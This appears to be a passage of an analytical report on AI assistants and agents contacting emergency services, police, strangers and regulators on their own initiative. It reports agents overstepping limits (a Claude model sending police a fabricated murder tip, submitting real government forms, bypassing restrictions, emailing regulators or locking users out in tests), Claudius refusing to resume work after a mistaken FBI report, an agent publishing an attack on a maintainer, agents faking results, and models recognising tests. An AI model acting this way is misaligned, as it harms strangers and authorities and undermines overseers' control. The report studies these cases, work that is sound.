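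A phone can't easily tell whether it is in a saddlebag or its owner has collapsed, because in both cases nobody responds to the screen. Android Central's *Android's Emergency SOS mishap is now a thing of the past* warned that the extra step could make it harder to get help in a real emergency, and Android Authority raised the same concern about the watch. Counting only accidental calls would make the new design look like a pure gain, because a control room's figures don't include people who failed to complete the three-second press.

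Some repairs avoid the trade-off between missed calls and false alarms. Fixing the fault that stops Gemini from connecting a call when a driver says "call 911" adds no false alarms except from drivers who ask for 911 without needing it. Treating "call an ambulance" as a request for 911 would add a few, from people who want a private transfer home from hospital, but Siri's cancel option deals with most of those. Better sensors can reduce both errors by giving the software stronger evidence.

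An assistant that reads conversations has a much harder task. People discuss crimes and illnesses in fiction, jokes and questions about past events, and they may use the same words as someone in a real emergency. Unlike a power button, the assistant can ask what is going on. In the Reddit user's account, Gemini had effectively asked, and the user had refused. An assistant that respected such refusals would avoid calls like this one, but it would also fail someone who refused while confused by a head injury or while an attacker was reading the screen.

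### What dispatchers do with silent, automated and AI-voiced calls

If an assistant dials 911 and the user says nothing, the call centre receives what looks like an accidental call from a pocket. In Minnesota, the call-taker tries to find out whether there is an emergency, and police may go to check if nobody can confirm that the call was a mistake. The state therefore asks people not to hang up after an accidental call, because the centre has to ring back if they do.

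In Britain, a mobile phone caller who can't speak can press 55 when prompted to show that the call is genuine. Full Fact's *Police can’t automatically track your location if you press 55* explains that this doesn't automatically give police the caller's location. Police also won't always send officers to a silent call. A mistaken call by an assistant is therefore perhaps less likely to bring officers in Britain than in Minnesota, though it still takes up an operator's time.

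Emergency services already have a category for calls that machines start. In *Call*, NENA, an American association for 911 workers, defines a "non-interactive Call" as one that starts automatically, carries data and opens no two-way conversation, typically with no person at the sending end. *Non-interactive Emergency Calls* (2020), an internet standard from the IETF, sets out how devices such as sensors and some medical monitors can send these alerts. A receiving system that supports the standard can recognise the alerts as data from a machine.

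A voice call by Gemini would not fit this category. Software would have started it, but it would arrive as an ordinary call from the user's number, and the call-taker would expect a person to speak. NENA set up a working group on connected devices and emergency-calling apps, and its possible tasks included deciding how such products should place automatic 911 calls. Labelling an assistant's calls as placed by software would be a useful start, because the call-taker could then ask the user whether they needed help instead of trying to interpret a silence.

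Dispatchers also receive calls made with artificial voices. The known cases are mostly swatting, in which someone reports an invented emergency to send armed police or other responders to a target. In August 2026, someone used an AI-generated voice to make a false bomb threat against Wheatland Union High School in California. Police responded overnight and the school cancelled classes, according to KBIA's *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, an NPR story. Deliberate deception is a different problem from an assistant misunderstanding its user, but dispatchers have to handle both kinds of call.

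APCO International, an association of public safety communications staff, and the Public Safety Threat Alliance, which shares information about cyber threats, surveyed people in the field between December 2025 and January 2026. Of 766 respondents, 641 reported at least one swatting incident in the previous year, and 68 of those reported more than ten. Another 60 couldn't track the number. The alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) also counts 262 instances in which call-takers encountered tactics involving AI-generated voices.

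That last figure is hard to interpret. It equals 34% of the number of respondents, but NPR reports that about 14% of dispatchers said they had been targeted with AI tools. The percentages may have different denominators; for example, 14% might be a share of all selections if respondents could select several techniques. APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* describes the 766 respondents as individual professionals, so colleagues at the same centre may have reported the same hoax. People affected by swatting were also probably more likely to respond.

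Respondents recognised the artificial voices by a robotic tone, flat rhythm or odd phrasing. This method will miss the best imitations and may count a real caller on a bad line as artificial. Mel Maier, APCO's chief executive, told NPR that the voices now sound natural and can pause or say "uh". APCO is developing training in which dispatchers ask for details too specific for an AI system to guess or find in public records.

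An assistant with a good reason to call might also struggle to answer such questions. If its user had collapsed, it might know the address but not which room they were in or whether they were breathing, and a dispatcher might reasonably take its vague answers for signs of a hoax. Maier and April Heinze, NENA's head of 911 operations, say that dispatchers will keep sending help whenever a call reports a threat to life, even when there are signs of swatting. This policy would protect the collapsed user, but it also means that an assistant that mistakenly reported a shooting could bring armed police to someone's home even if the dispatcher doubted the report.

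## What happens when an agent contacts strangers or files a false report?

A false report can also reach the police in writing, with no dispatcher to ask questions. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the AI company Anthropic's cheaper models, sent the Philadelphia Police Department a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through the department's website PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. Both the police and Anthropic have confirmed this, so the evidence is much firmer than for Gemini's alleged 911 call.

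### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model thought up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out, so no user had asked for the tip. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and it asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page didn't describe a suspect. The model also left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the police could not have got in touch.

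Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, signing in to websites, opening accounts, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out submitting forms in general. The ban on personal data may explain why the model left the contact fields blank. Only the rule against destructive submissions might have covered the tip. Most people would agree that sending murder detectives a false lead is destructive, but in software the word usually means deleting or overwriting data, and submitting a tip form only adds a message.

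The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never went to investigators. ABC News reports that officials did not explain why. The filter may have reacted to the missing contact details, the wording or some technical sign that software had filled in the form. If the cause was the missing details, a tip with an invented name and phone number might have got through. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* reports that staff normally review tips before passing them on, so a person would probably have read this one if the filter had let it through. The tip was anonymous, named a street that was already public and described no one, so it would have been easy to dismiss. An invented car or jacket would have given detectives something to look for.

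Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. ABC News and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) both date that notice to 7 October. UA.News gives 8 October, which is probably the date of the company's meeting with the police. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) places that meeting on the day after the notice.

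The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the incident. Anthropic had begun reviewing its test transcripts in July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. But it didn't find this incident until late September. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have had it for more than 11 weeks before anyone told them it was false.

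The White House also responded. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that administration officials said on 9 October they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. A duty to notify would shorten the nine days but not the 72, because a company can't report an action it hasn't noticed.

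### Did the model break its instructions?

UA.News, retelling a story from Ars Technica, reports that Anthropic had told the model to fill in forms but stop before submitting them. If so, the model disobeyed a direct instruction when it sent the tip. But ABC News quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The two versions describe different tests of the same model. According to Search Engine Journal, the instruction to stop before submitting came from another evaluation, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted forms several times because it expected a further confirmation page. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, also treats the premature submissions as a separate incident. In Philadelphia, the model therefore stayed within the wording of its instructions, unless one reads "destructive"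 broadly. An action is unauthorised if the user or operator neither requested nor allowed it, and Anthropic's instructions arguably allowed the Philadelphia submission.

A rule against submitting forms might have prevented the Philadelphia tip. In the other test, the model already had this rule but broke it because it misjudged which click would submit the form. Some websites show a summary after the last question and wait for approval, while others send everything as soon as the visitor presses "Continue". An agent told to stop just before submitting may not find out which click submits the form until it has already clicked.

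In a third case, an unreleased research model was supposed to work on a practice copy of a government form, but it submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. This fits Anthropic's general explanation, which Anderson quotes, that most of the behaviour is "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The explanation doesn't fit the murder tip, because the model completed its task there without difficulty.

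The number of visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted is uncertain. UA.News relays a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that they submitted 20 incomplete applications through a State Department form and that nobody processed them. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* attributes the same figure to Anthropic itself. That attribution is probably a mistake, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved. The visa applications may be among the cases it describes, but there is no public confirmation.

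Anthropic's report also covers agents that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data and used link-shortening services to escape a limit on one of their tools. The company considers all of this much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September, and says the cases had minimal real-world impact. That fairly describes what happened, but in Philadelphia the impact stayed small because of the police's own spam filter.

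### Why the model invented a witness

Entrepreneur's article includes the question "Is Claude a snitch?" and suggests that the model tried to blow the whistle on a homicide. A whistleblower has evidence of wrongdoing, or believes they do, whereas this model had a public webpage about a crime the police already knew about. Models sometimes report suspected wrongdoing out of apparent concern, but nothing known about this case suggests that this happened here.

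The task itself suggests a simpler explanation. The model had to think of something a visitor might do on each page and then do it. On a page for submitting tips, the obvious action is to submit one. The model had no information to put in the form, so it made up the kind of thing people write there. A model also fills in a missing detail when it picks a brightness for someone who asks for romantic lighting, but that choice is harmless.

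Anthropic reads the transcript similarly. According to Search Engine Journal, the company thinks Claude was creating example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis may change its view. Outsiders have to take some of this on trust, because Anthropic is judging its own model. A transcript also may not show what led a model to write something.

But the tip's text also suggests, independently of Anthropic's account, that it was written as an example. It has the usual parts of a tip but no usable content. It refers to a description that the page never gave, whereas someone who wanted to mislead detectives would have described a person. It also invites a reply without saying where to send one, and anyone trying to help the detectives would have left a phone number.

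The police still had reason to object. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, they complained of fabricated information presented "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". Laws on false reports often depend on what the sender knew or intended, but a detective reading the tip would have had to treat it as a possible witness's account. The model's example was risky because it was realistic and the form was real. A human tester who needed to try the form would probably have typed "test", which would have wasted a little time but wouldn't have sent anyone looking for a suspect.

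### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic told the police that it had ended the automated testing process and added a further check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times. Search Engine Journal reports that it has since cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch this sort of behaviour. The cutoff previously applied only to some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. The company has also dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and restricted tools such as the one Claude uses to fetch webpages.

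Cutting off internet access is the strongest of these measures because it works even if the instructions have gaps and the model makes a bad choice. In an offline copy of the Philadelphia page, the same invented tip would not have reached anyone. But the measure is temporary and hard to maintain for a company that wants its agents to use the web. Public benchmarks of web search run on the live internet by default.

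Anthropic has also built software that detects and blocks such actions, and reports that it stopped all the known cases when tested on them. This is weak evidence about future cases, since the company built the software knowing what had gone wrong. The software runs during most but not all evaluations and internal agent use of Anthropic's frontier models. Anthropic is also fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions, but that would do little to stop a model that sends a tip because nobody told it not to.

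In its report, Anthropic announces no change to web access in the products that customers use. Many customers want Claude to fill in forms on real websites, so Anthropic can't simply remove that access.

### An agent attacks a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent published an article that, unlike the Philadelphia tip, attacked a person by name. Its target was Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. The agent was called MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the software that also sent the 500 messages in Chris Boyd's case.

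The agent had proposed a small change that it said would make some of matplotlib's code run faster. Shambaugh turned it down because the maintainers had set aside this easy task for people learning to contribute. The agent then looked into his past work on the project and published a blog post with his name in the title. It accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice, and speculated that he felt threatened by AI. It linked to the post in the public discussion of its rejected code and later published an apology.

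Shambaugh wrote on his blog that he could live with one angry article, but that the same method might seriously harm someone with a secret to protect. He also worried that an employer's AI system might one day find the article and take it seriously. He had no obvious person to complain to because the agent's owner was anonymous, whereas the police in Philadelphia learned which company was responsible.

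People disagreed about how much the agent had done by itself. GitHub, the website where matplotlib's developers work, shows which account posted a comment, but not whether a person typed it or told an agent to write it. Some readers suspected that a human had written the article or told the agent to write it.

A few days later, someone who claimed to run the agent contacted Shambaugh anonymously and called the agent a social experiment. This person denied ordering the article or reading it before publication, but admitted telling the agent to handle responses without asking. They also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right.

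Shambaugh came to think that the agent had probably written the article without a direct order. He pointed out that the account was active day and night for more than two days around that time, which would be hard for a person to keep up. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the owner could still have sent it a short message such as "write something about him". The owner's statement is also weak evidence, because the owner is anonymous and has good reason to blame the agent for insulting a stranger.

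The owner bears some responsibility even if nobody asked the agent to attack. By their own account, they gave it a combative character, a blog and permission to deal with critics on its own, so an attack on someone who said no was foreseeable.

Agents have also approached maintainers during safety tests. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real GitHub project, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*.

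### Thank-you emails from AI Village

An agent with a friendly goal can also bother strangers. The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies pursue shared goals. Each agent has its own computer and can send email. On 25 December 2025, the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness, and some of them decided to thank well-known programmers. Claude Opus 4.5 sent an effusive email to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. He responded furiously on Bluesky.

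Nobody at Sage had told the agents to write to Pike. The programmer Simon Willison went through the project's public logs and found that Claude had got Pike's address from a technical record of his code changes on GitHub. A determined reader could therefore find the address, but Pike had not put it there to invite messages from strangers.

Email wasn't in the goal either. But an agent that has an email account and can't act physically has few other ways to be kind to someone, and famous programmers are easy to find online. By counting the messages they sent, the agents could also report a productive day without knowing whether any recipient was pleased.

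Rob Pike was angry even though the email was signed with Claude's name and he knew an AI had written it. Labelling a message as coming from an AI prevents deception, but the recipient still has to open it, work out what it is and decide whether to answer. Willison argued that a human should decide whether to take up another person's time. A single thank-you email takes up little time, but an agent can write thousands for almost nothing, while a person has to put some effort into each one.

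Sage responded by telling its agents not to send unsolicited emails. This gave the agents a rule they had lacked, but they still had to judge which emails were unsolicited. A Christmas greeting to a stranger clearly is, while a question to a charity that publishes an address for enquiries is harder to classify.

The organisers had also had some warning, because they had already reported that Claude agents in the project sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks, and that most contained errors or fabrications. Most of those emails never reached anyone because the agents had made up the addresses, but the agent that contacted Pike found a real one. A more capable agent can be a greater nuisance, even if its messages are more accurate, because more of them reach people.

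### Rules that leave out the recipient

In Philadelphia, at matplotlib and in AI Village, people gave an agent a broad goal and access to the outside world but forgot to tell it how to treat the people it might reach.

| Case | Goal | Open channel | What the instructions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | Invent and perform tasks on random webpages | Live web forms | Whether somebody would read and act on a submission |
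| Article about Shambaugh | Contribute to scientific software | A GitHub account and a blog | How to treat someone who says no |
| AI Village emails | Do random acts of kindness | Email | Whether the recipients wanted to hear from an agent |

The entries for the matplotlib agent rest mainly on its anonymous owner's account.

Anthropic's bans on logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases are sensible, and they mostly protect accounts, money and private information. None of them concerns the person who reads what the model sends. That person is easy to overlook when writing instructions for a test, because the tester pictures only a model and a set of webpages.

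A human assistant asked to try things on random websites would have skipped the murder tips without being told the rule, because they would picture a detective reading the form. If asked, Claude would very probably have said that false tips to the police are wrong. But nobody asked, and the task presented the page as one more place to find something to do. In a webpage's code, a homicide tip form can look much like a newsletter sign-up, with a few text boxes and a button.

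A narrower goal would have helped in each case. An agent told to test the search function on ten named websites has no reason to contact the police, and one told to thank the project's own volunteers has no reason to look for Rob Pike's address. Broad goals are popular because they save people from specifying each step, but they let the agent choose whom to contact. An agent that visits pages at random will eventually reach one where a false entry matters, such as a form for complaints about doctors or reports of missing children.

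## Why do some models report suspected wrongdoing without being asked?

In unprompted reporting, a model tells an outside body about suspected wrongdoing on its own initiative. Researchers and journalists often call this whistleblowing. In a test that Anthropic published in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 found detailed evidence of fraud at a drug company and emailed US regulators, although nobody had asked it to contact anyone. By contrast, the model that sent Philadelphia's police a false murder tip had no evidence about the crime.

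Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which covers the safety tests behind their release, describes a simulation in which the model worked as a company's information management assistant and had an email tool. A simulated user asked it a simple question that had little to do with fraud at the company. Before replying, the model investigated the fraud and sent an email meant for a regulator, so the user had no chance to intervene. The company, its staff and the fraud were all invented, and no regulator received the email.

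In the email, the model accused executives of planning to report 87 serious adverse events instead of 142 for a fictional drug called Zenavex, describe three deaths as unrelated to the drug and destroy the original data. It addressed the email to the Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, and copied the financial regulator's whistleblower address and the news organisation ProPublica. It signed as "AI Assistant" but gave its job as clinical data analyst and offered to testify, so a real official might have wondered whether a person had written it.

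Anthropic had encouraged this kind of behaviour through the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. In it, Anthropic told Claude to act boldly in service of its values and "follow your conscience to make the right decision", even if that conflicted with routine procedures. A human employee given those instructions might also have concluded that they didn't have to use the usual channels.

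Anthropic found that Opus 4 frequently took drastic action when three conditions were met: its users were doing something egregiously wrong, it had command-line access to a computer, and its system prompt included a phrase such as "take initiative". It emailed journalists and police in bulk, or locked users out of systems. Subtler prompts, without a direct call for boldness, led to similar but somewhat less extreme actions.

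The evidence in the Zenavex test was also unusually good. The model wrote in its email that it had a memo setting out the plan, the original trial data and minutes of the board meeting that approved the fraud. An agent in a real company is more likely to see half of an email thread and a spreadsheet with no explanation. Anthropic warned that such reports could misfire if a model had incomplete or misleading information.

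Many people first heard about the test from a social media post by Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, who wrote that Claude would contact the press and regulators if it thought a user was doing something egregiously immoral. According to BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025), he later deleted the post and explained that this behavior was "not possible in normal usage" and needed unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. That should reassure someone chatting with Claude in an app that can't send email, but it is less reassuring for a business that gives an agent an email account and tells it to use its initiative. In its system card, Anthropic advises users to be careful with such instructions.

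Anthropic also wrote that the behaviour wasn't new, but that Opus 4 engaged in it somewhat more readily than earlier models. It used software to search 414 test transcripts for surprising high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested, and found 58 cases for Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. These counts include actions other than reports to outsiders. It is also unclear whether each model had 414 transcripts or the four models shared them. Opus 4's rate would be 14% in the first case and could be more than half in the second. The ranking is more useful than either percentage. Sonnet 4 came out together with Opus 4 and had the fewest cases, so newer models don't always take more initiative.

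### Claudius and the two-dollar fee

Claude has also tried to report a crime on very poor evidence. Anthropic had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending-machine business to test how well AI can work independently. BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI*, which draws on an interview with the TV programme *60 Minutes*, reports that Claudius went ten days without a sale, decided to close the business, and then noticed that the business was still paying a $2 fee. It wrote to the FBI's cybercrime division about "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime" and the seizure of funds from a closed account.

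The FBI never received the message, because Anthropic's team controlled Claudius's outgoing communications. The team told Claudius to carry on with its work, but it refused. It replied that the matter now belonged to law enforcement and that it would take no further action.

The fee probably had an ordinary explanation. Claudius had decided by itself that the business was closed, which wouldn't have stopped a regular charge. A human manager would have asked someone what the $2 was for. Claudius had some reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic's staff had been invited to try to scam it as part of the experiment, but a small recurring charge is weak evidence of a cybercrime. BGR's account doesn't include Claudius's instructions, so we can't tell from it whether they encouraged boldness as the Zenavex prompt did.

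The control on outgoing mail kept a false report from reaching the FBI, but Claudius still treated the charge on the account as an ongoing crime and stopped working as a result. Its operators had to deal with a problem that might otherwise have gone to an FBI agent. That was better, because the operators could see the account and explain the charge.

### SnitchBench

Theo Browne, a software developer, built a free test called SnitchBench to find out whether other companies' models would behave like Opus 4. In the test, a model works for Veridian Healthcare, a fictional company that is falsifying drug trial results. The model receives four increasingly incriminating internal documents, which begin with tampered data and end with a patient's death, according to dev.ua's *Whistleblower Champion*. The model can use tools such as email or a command line, and the test records whether it contacts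 the authorities or the media.

The prompt is similar to Anthropic's. CNews' *Искусственный интеллект склонен доносить властям на своих хозяев и пользователей* (2025), a Russian news report, describes instructions to follow values such as honesty and transparency, and to act on conscience even if this threatens standard procedures. Browne's charts covered several versions of Claude and Google's Gemini. Willison (2025), in *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM*, concluded that the behaviour was less specific to Claude than people had assumed. For a scenario labelled "boldly act email and logs", he reports that the government was contacted in 77.8% of cases.

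When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Browne tested it and claimed that it always reported. He joked that a Tesla with Grok would call the police if its driver went one mile an hour over the limit, according to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* (2025). SnitchBench has no scenario with a minor offence, so his evidence doesn't show how serious wrongdoing must be before the model reports it. The model might report a company's concealment of deaths in every run and still ignore speeding.

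SnitchBench, an informal test by one developer, shows that models from different companies can report suspected wrongdoing without being asked. But all its results depend on a single story about falsified drug trials, so a model that reacts strongly to that subject will seem to report wrongdoing often. And because Browne borrowed so much from Anthropic's test, his results can't independently show that models report in other circumstances.

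*What can be learned from scary demos?*, an online essay, uses SnitchBench to examine a more general difficulty with tests of this kind. A striking result in a strange situation proves that a model is capable of the behaviour. Whether it will matter in practice also depends on how strange the situation is and how many real ones resemble it. Nobody is likely to give a model Browne's exact prompt, but a company could easily write something similar in spirit. In the essay's example, a model that was supposed to generate audit logs for internal documents emailed the FBI instead. Companies might well assign that kind of task to an agent, so the scenario is less far-fetched than its plot suggests.

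### What changes the rate

In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal, Xiao, Bergman and Stickland gave agents tasks in a varied set of scenarios with staged misconduct, and changed parts of the situation to see what made models report. They counted a model as whistleblowing if it disclosed suspected misconduct to someone outside the conversation, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge. This definition seems broader than contacting the authorities, because someone in the same company can also be outside the conversation.

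| Change | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|
| Using a different family of models | Rates varied widely |
| Giving the agent a more complex task | Fewer reports |
| Encouraging it in the system prompt to act morally | Substantially more reports |
| Giving it more tools and a detailed workflow | Fewer reports |

The result for moral wording matters most to developers because such wording is easy to add. A company might put "act with integrity" in a customer-service agent's prompt to stop it from lying to customers, without realising that the phrase could also make the agent more willing to send customers' records to a regulator.

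The effect of complexity has several possible causes. A model with a long list of tasks may pay less attention to an incriminating document, treat it as irrelevant to the job, or notice the misconduct but give priority to finishing its work. In each case, simple tests such as the Zenavex scenario, where the user asked an easy question, would overstate how often an agent with many tasks reports wrongdoing. But overlooking serious fraud because of a heavy workload doesn't show better judgement than reporting it.

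Agrawal and colleagues also checked whether the models recognised the scenarios as tests. They examined the models' visible behaviour and used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of a given idea in a model's internal activity. Both methods showed less awareness of being tested than in comparable earlier work. This makes their results more convincing than those from a theatrical scenario, though the models may still have had some awareness of being tested.

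### Do current models still do this?

Anthropic has continued to measure this behaviour in newer models, calling it "whistleblowing" and defining it as "Unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing". Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reported a "consistently low but nonnegligible" rate of whistleblowing and related sabotage for moral reasons, somewhat lower than in Opus 4. The behaviour appeared only when a large organisation seemed to be knowingly covering up something severe, such as poisoning a widely used water supply or hiding dangerous side effects of a drug. Claude then typically used simulated tools to send confidential information to regulators or journalists.

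Anthropic said it did not intend this behaviour. It advised users not to combine powerful tools with information that a reasonable person would take as evidence of a serious cover-up. That advice is hard for some customers to follow. A law firm that uses an agent to search a client's files for evidence of fraud is combining both, and it can't remove the evidence without defeating the purpose of the search.

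The most recent results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. Opus 5 either scored lower than the recent Claude models it was compared with, or differed by no more than noise, on whistleblowing and the other measures of surprising behaviour on the model's own initiative. One of those measures, "unsanctioned third-party contact", covers messages sent on a user's behalf without the user's approval. The unwanted texts that people have complained about are closer to this measure than to whistleblowing, which must be intended to expose wrongdoing.

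Anthropic obtains these scores by having one AI model investigate another. The investigator invents a situation, plays the user and gives the other model simulated tools or access to an isolated computer. For Opus 5, it used about 1,600 scenario descriptions twice each, for about 3,200 investigations. A third model then scored every transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including some unrelated to the scenario, so a conversation about personal finance also receives a score for whistleblowing.

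The resulting average doesn't measure how often a model reports wrongdoing when it has the chance. Suppose a model leaks documents in 20 of 3,200 investigations, and each leak scores 10 while everything else scores 1. Its average would be a reassuringly low 1.06 or so, whether 20 or 2,000 of the scenarios gave it evidence of a crime and a way to report it. With 20, the model would have reported every time, and with 2,000, it would have reported 1% of the time. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are hard to interpret and mainly useful for comparing models.

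Even comparisons between scores require care, because Anthropic revises its grading criteria for each generation of models, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The company tests all the models within one card in the same way, but a score from November 2025 and one from July 2026 may measure different things. It also cautions that a low score doesn't rule a behaviour out, because real use involves far more conversations than any test. So there is good evidence that the tendency to report wrongdoing weakened between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and that Opus 5 is no worse than its immediate predecessors, but a company can't use these scores to work out how likely its own agent is to report it.

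Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention the possibility. Opus 5 is better still. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested it for a different kind of misbehaviour, found that it could tell real usage data from artificial reproductions with 95% accuracy when comparing them in pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A model that suspects a test might hold back because its developer disapproves of such reports, or it might report because the scenario seems designed to see whether it will do the right thing. Tests could therefore understate or overstate how often models report wrongdoing in real use.

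There is little evidence from outside of testing. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, a commentary on the early findings, mentions no known case outside research. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and earlier versions of it before release. It listed problems such as attempts to get around network restrictions and to guess a password, but no reports to an outside body. This suggests that such reports are rare in ordinary technical work, where an agent seldom comes across a crime. It is weaker evidence about agents that handle a hospital's complaints or a bank's accounts.

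### Which explanations fit?

The prompt clearly affects how often models report suspected wrongdoing. When Agrawal and colleagues changed its moral wording, the reporting rate changed substantially, which is much better evidence than a single dramatic transcript. But the prompt can't explain everything. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 also acted under subtler instructions, and Agrawal and colleagues found that different model families reacted very differently. Something in the models' training must affect how they respond to the same prompt.

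O'Reilly's commentary describes a common explanation, that the model's instructions conflict. A developer may tell a model to avoid helping with illegal activity and to respect users' privacy. If the model then finds a crime in a user's files and regards silence as a form of help, it can't fully satisfy both instructions. The conflict explains why the situation is difficult for the model, but not why it contacts a regulator instead of refusing to continue. In the Zenavex case, the prompt partly resolved the conflict by telling Claude to put its conscience above routine.

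Models may also report wrongdoing because they lack other ways to object. If an agent has an email account and little else, an email is the obvious way to act on a fraud. Agrawal and colleagues saw fewer reports when they provided more tools and a detailed workflow, which fits this explanation. However, a workflow also defines the agent's job more precisely, and that could reduce reporting even if none of the new tools were useful for raising concerns. Opus 4 also could have told the user what it had found, though this may have seemed pointless or risky in a company whose board had approved the fraud.

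Agents sometimes create their own channel for complaints. РБК-Україна's *"Гаряча лінія" для штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report based on a TechCrunch story, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind had 100 agents solve mathematical problems. One agent found a loophole that let it fake results, and the trick spread to others. About a quarter of the agents began checking the suspicious proofs, declared a boycott and used a tool meant for reporting software bugs to alert humans. Overall, 24 agents raised the alarm and 14 cheated. The agents reported to people involved in the experiment, not to an outside authority, which suggests that a nearby channel can be enough. But the report doesn't describe a comparison group without the bug tool, so it can't show that the tool kept the agents from going elsewhere.

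In a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, only a few considered raising the alarm and none did, according to РБК-Україна. If models had a strong general tendency to expose wrongdoing, we would expect at least one report from such a large group. Whether they report evidently depends on the situation, and perhaps on who is doing wrong. Opus 4 reported a company's executives, while these agents would have had to report other agents working on the same task.

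Some researchers are now giving agents a channel for reporting suspected wrongdoing. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, built a hotline that an agent can use just by opening a web page, because the message is part of the web address. Another service accepts a line of text from an agent that has a command line and full internet access. If a lack of other options is an important reason why agents write to regulators and journalists, agents with access to such hotlines should do so less often. Comparing otherwise identical agents with and without a hotline would test this directly.

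Learned ethical norms and the imitation of a familiar story are the hardest explanations to separate. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a model that has learned to care about preventing harm might conclude that it should warn a regulator about a dangerous drug. The findings for Opus 4.5 fit this explanation, because the model reported only apparently severe wrongdoing. The Claudius case fits it badly, because a $2 fee harms almost nobody and a model weighing the consequences would have had little reason to involve the FBI.

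Models are also trained on many news stories and novels about whistleblowers. In such stories, an internal memo, three deaths and a date for destroying the evidence often lead to someone alerting the authorities just in time. Opus 4's email follows these conventions closely, with an urgent subject line and a warning that only immediate intervention could save the data. Claudius also wrote about something trivial in the style of a crime report. On another occasion, it took on the role of a human shopkeeper, telling a customer to meet it and saying it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

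Anthropic has direct evidence that a model can pick up a fictional situation from its training data. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it were in one of the company's published experiments, and referred to the made-up demands of a chicken producer called Jones Foods. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts of the experiment that had ended up in the training data. Further training mostly removed the behaviour, and the company thinks the transcripts are very unlikely to have affected the model more broadly. The episode makes it more plausible that whistleblowing comes from stories, though it doesn't prove it.

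The Zenavex test and SnitchBench don't show which of the two accounts is right, because both tests combine serious harm with a dramatic plot. An experiment would need to vary the harm and the drama independently. In one version, a dull table of hospital data would show that many patients were dying from a known fault, without any incriminating memo or deadline. In another, executives would exchange sinister emails and plan to shred documents to hide a small overspend on office furniture. A model guided by ethical norms should be more likely to report the deaths than the overspend, and a model that follows a familiar plot should do the reverse.

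## Should an assistant ever contact the authorities on its own?

The best-known experiments on unprompted reporting involve fraud, and an agent that discovers fraud can usually wait a day for a human to check the evidence. The case for acting alone is stronger when someone is about to be killed. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to get into a hospital's staff car park, and adds that his ex-wife finishes work at eleven and he will be waiting for her with a gun. Most people would blame a human secretary who read that message and told nobody.

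### The duty to warn

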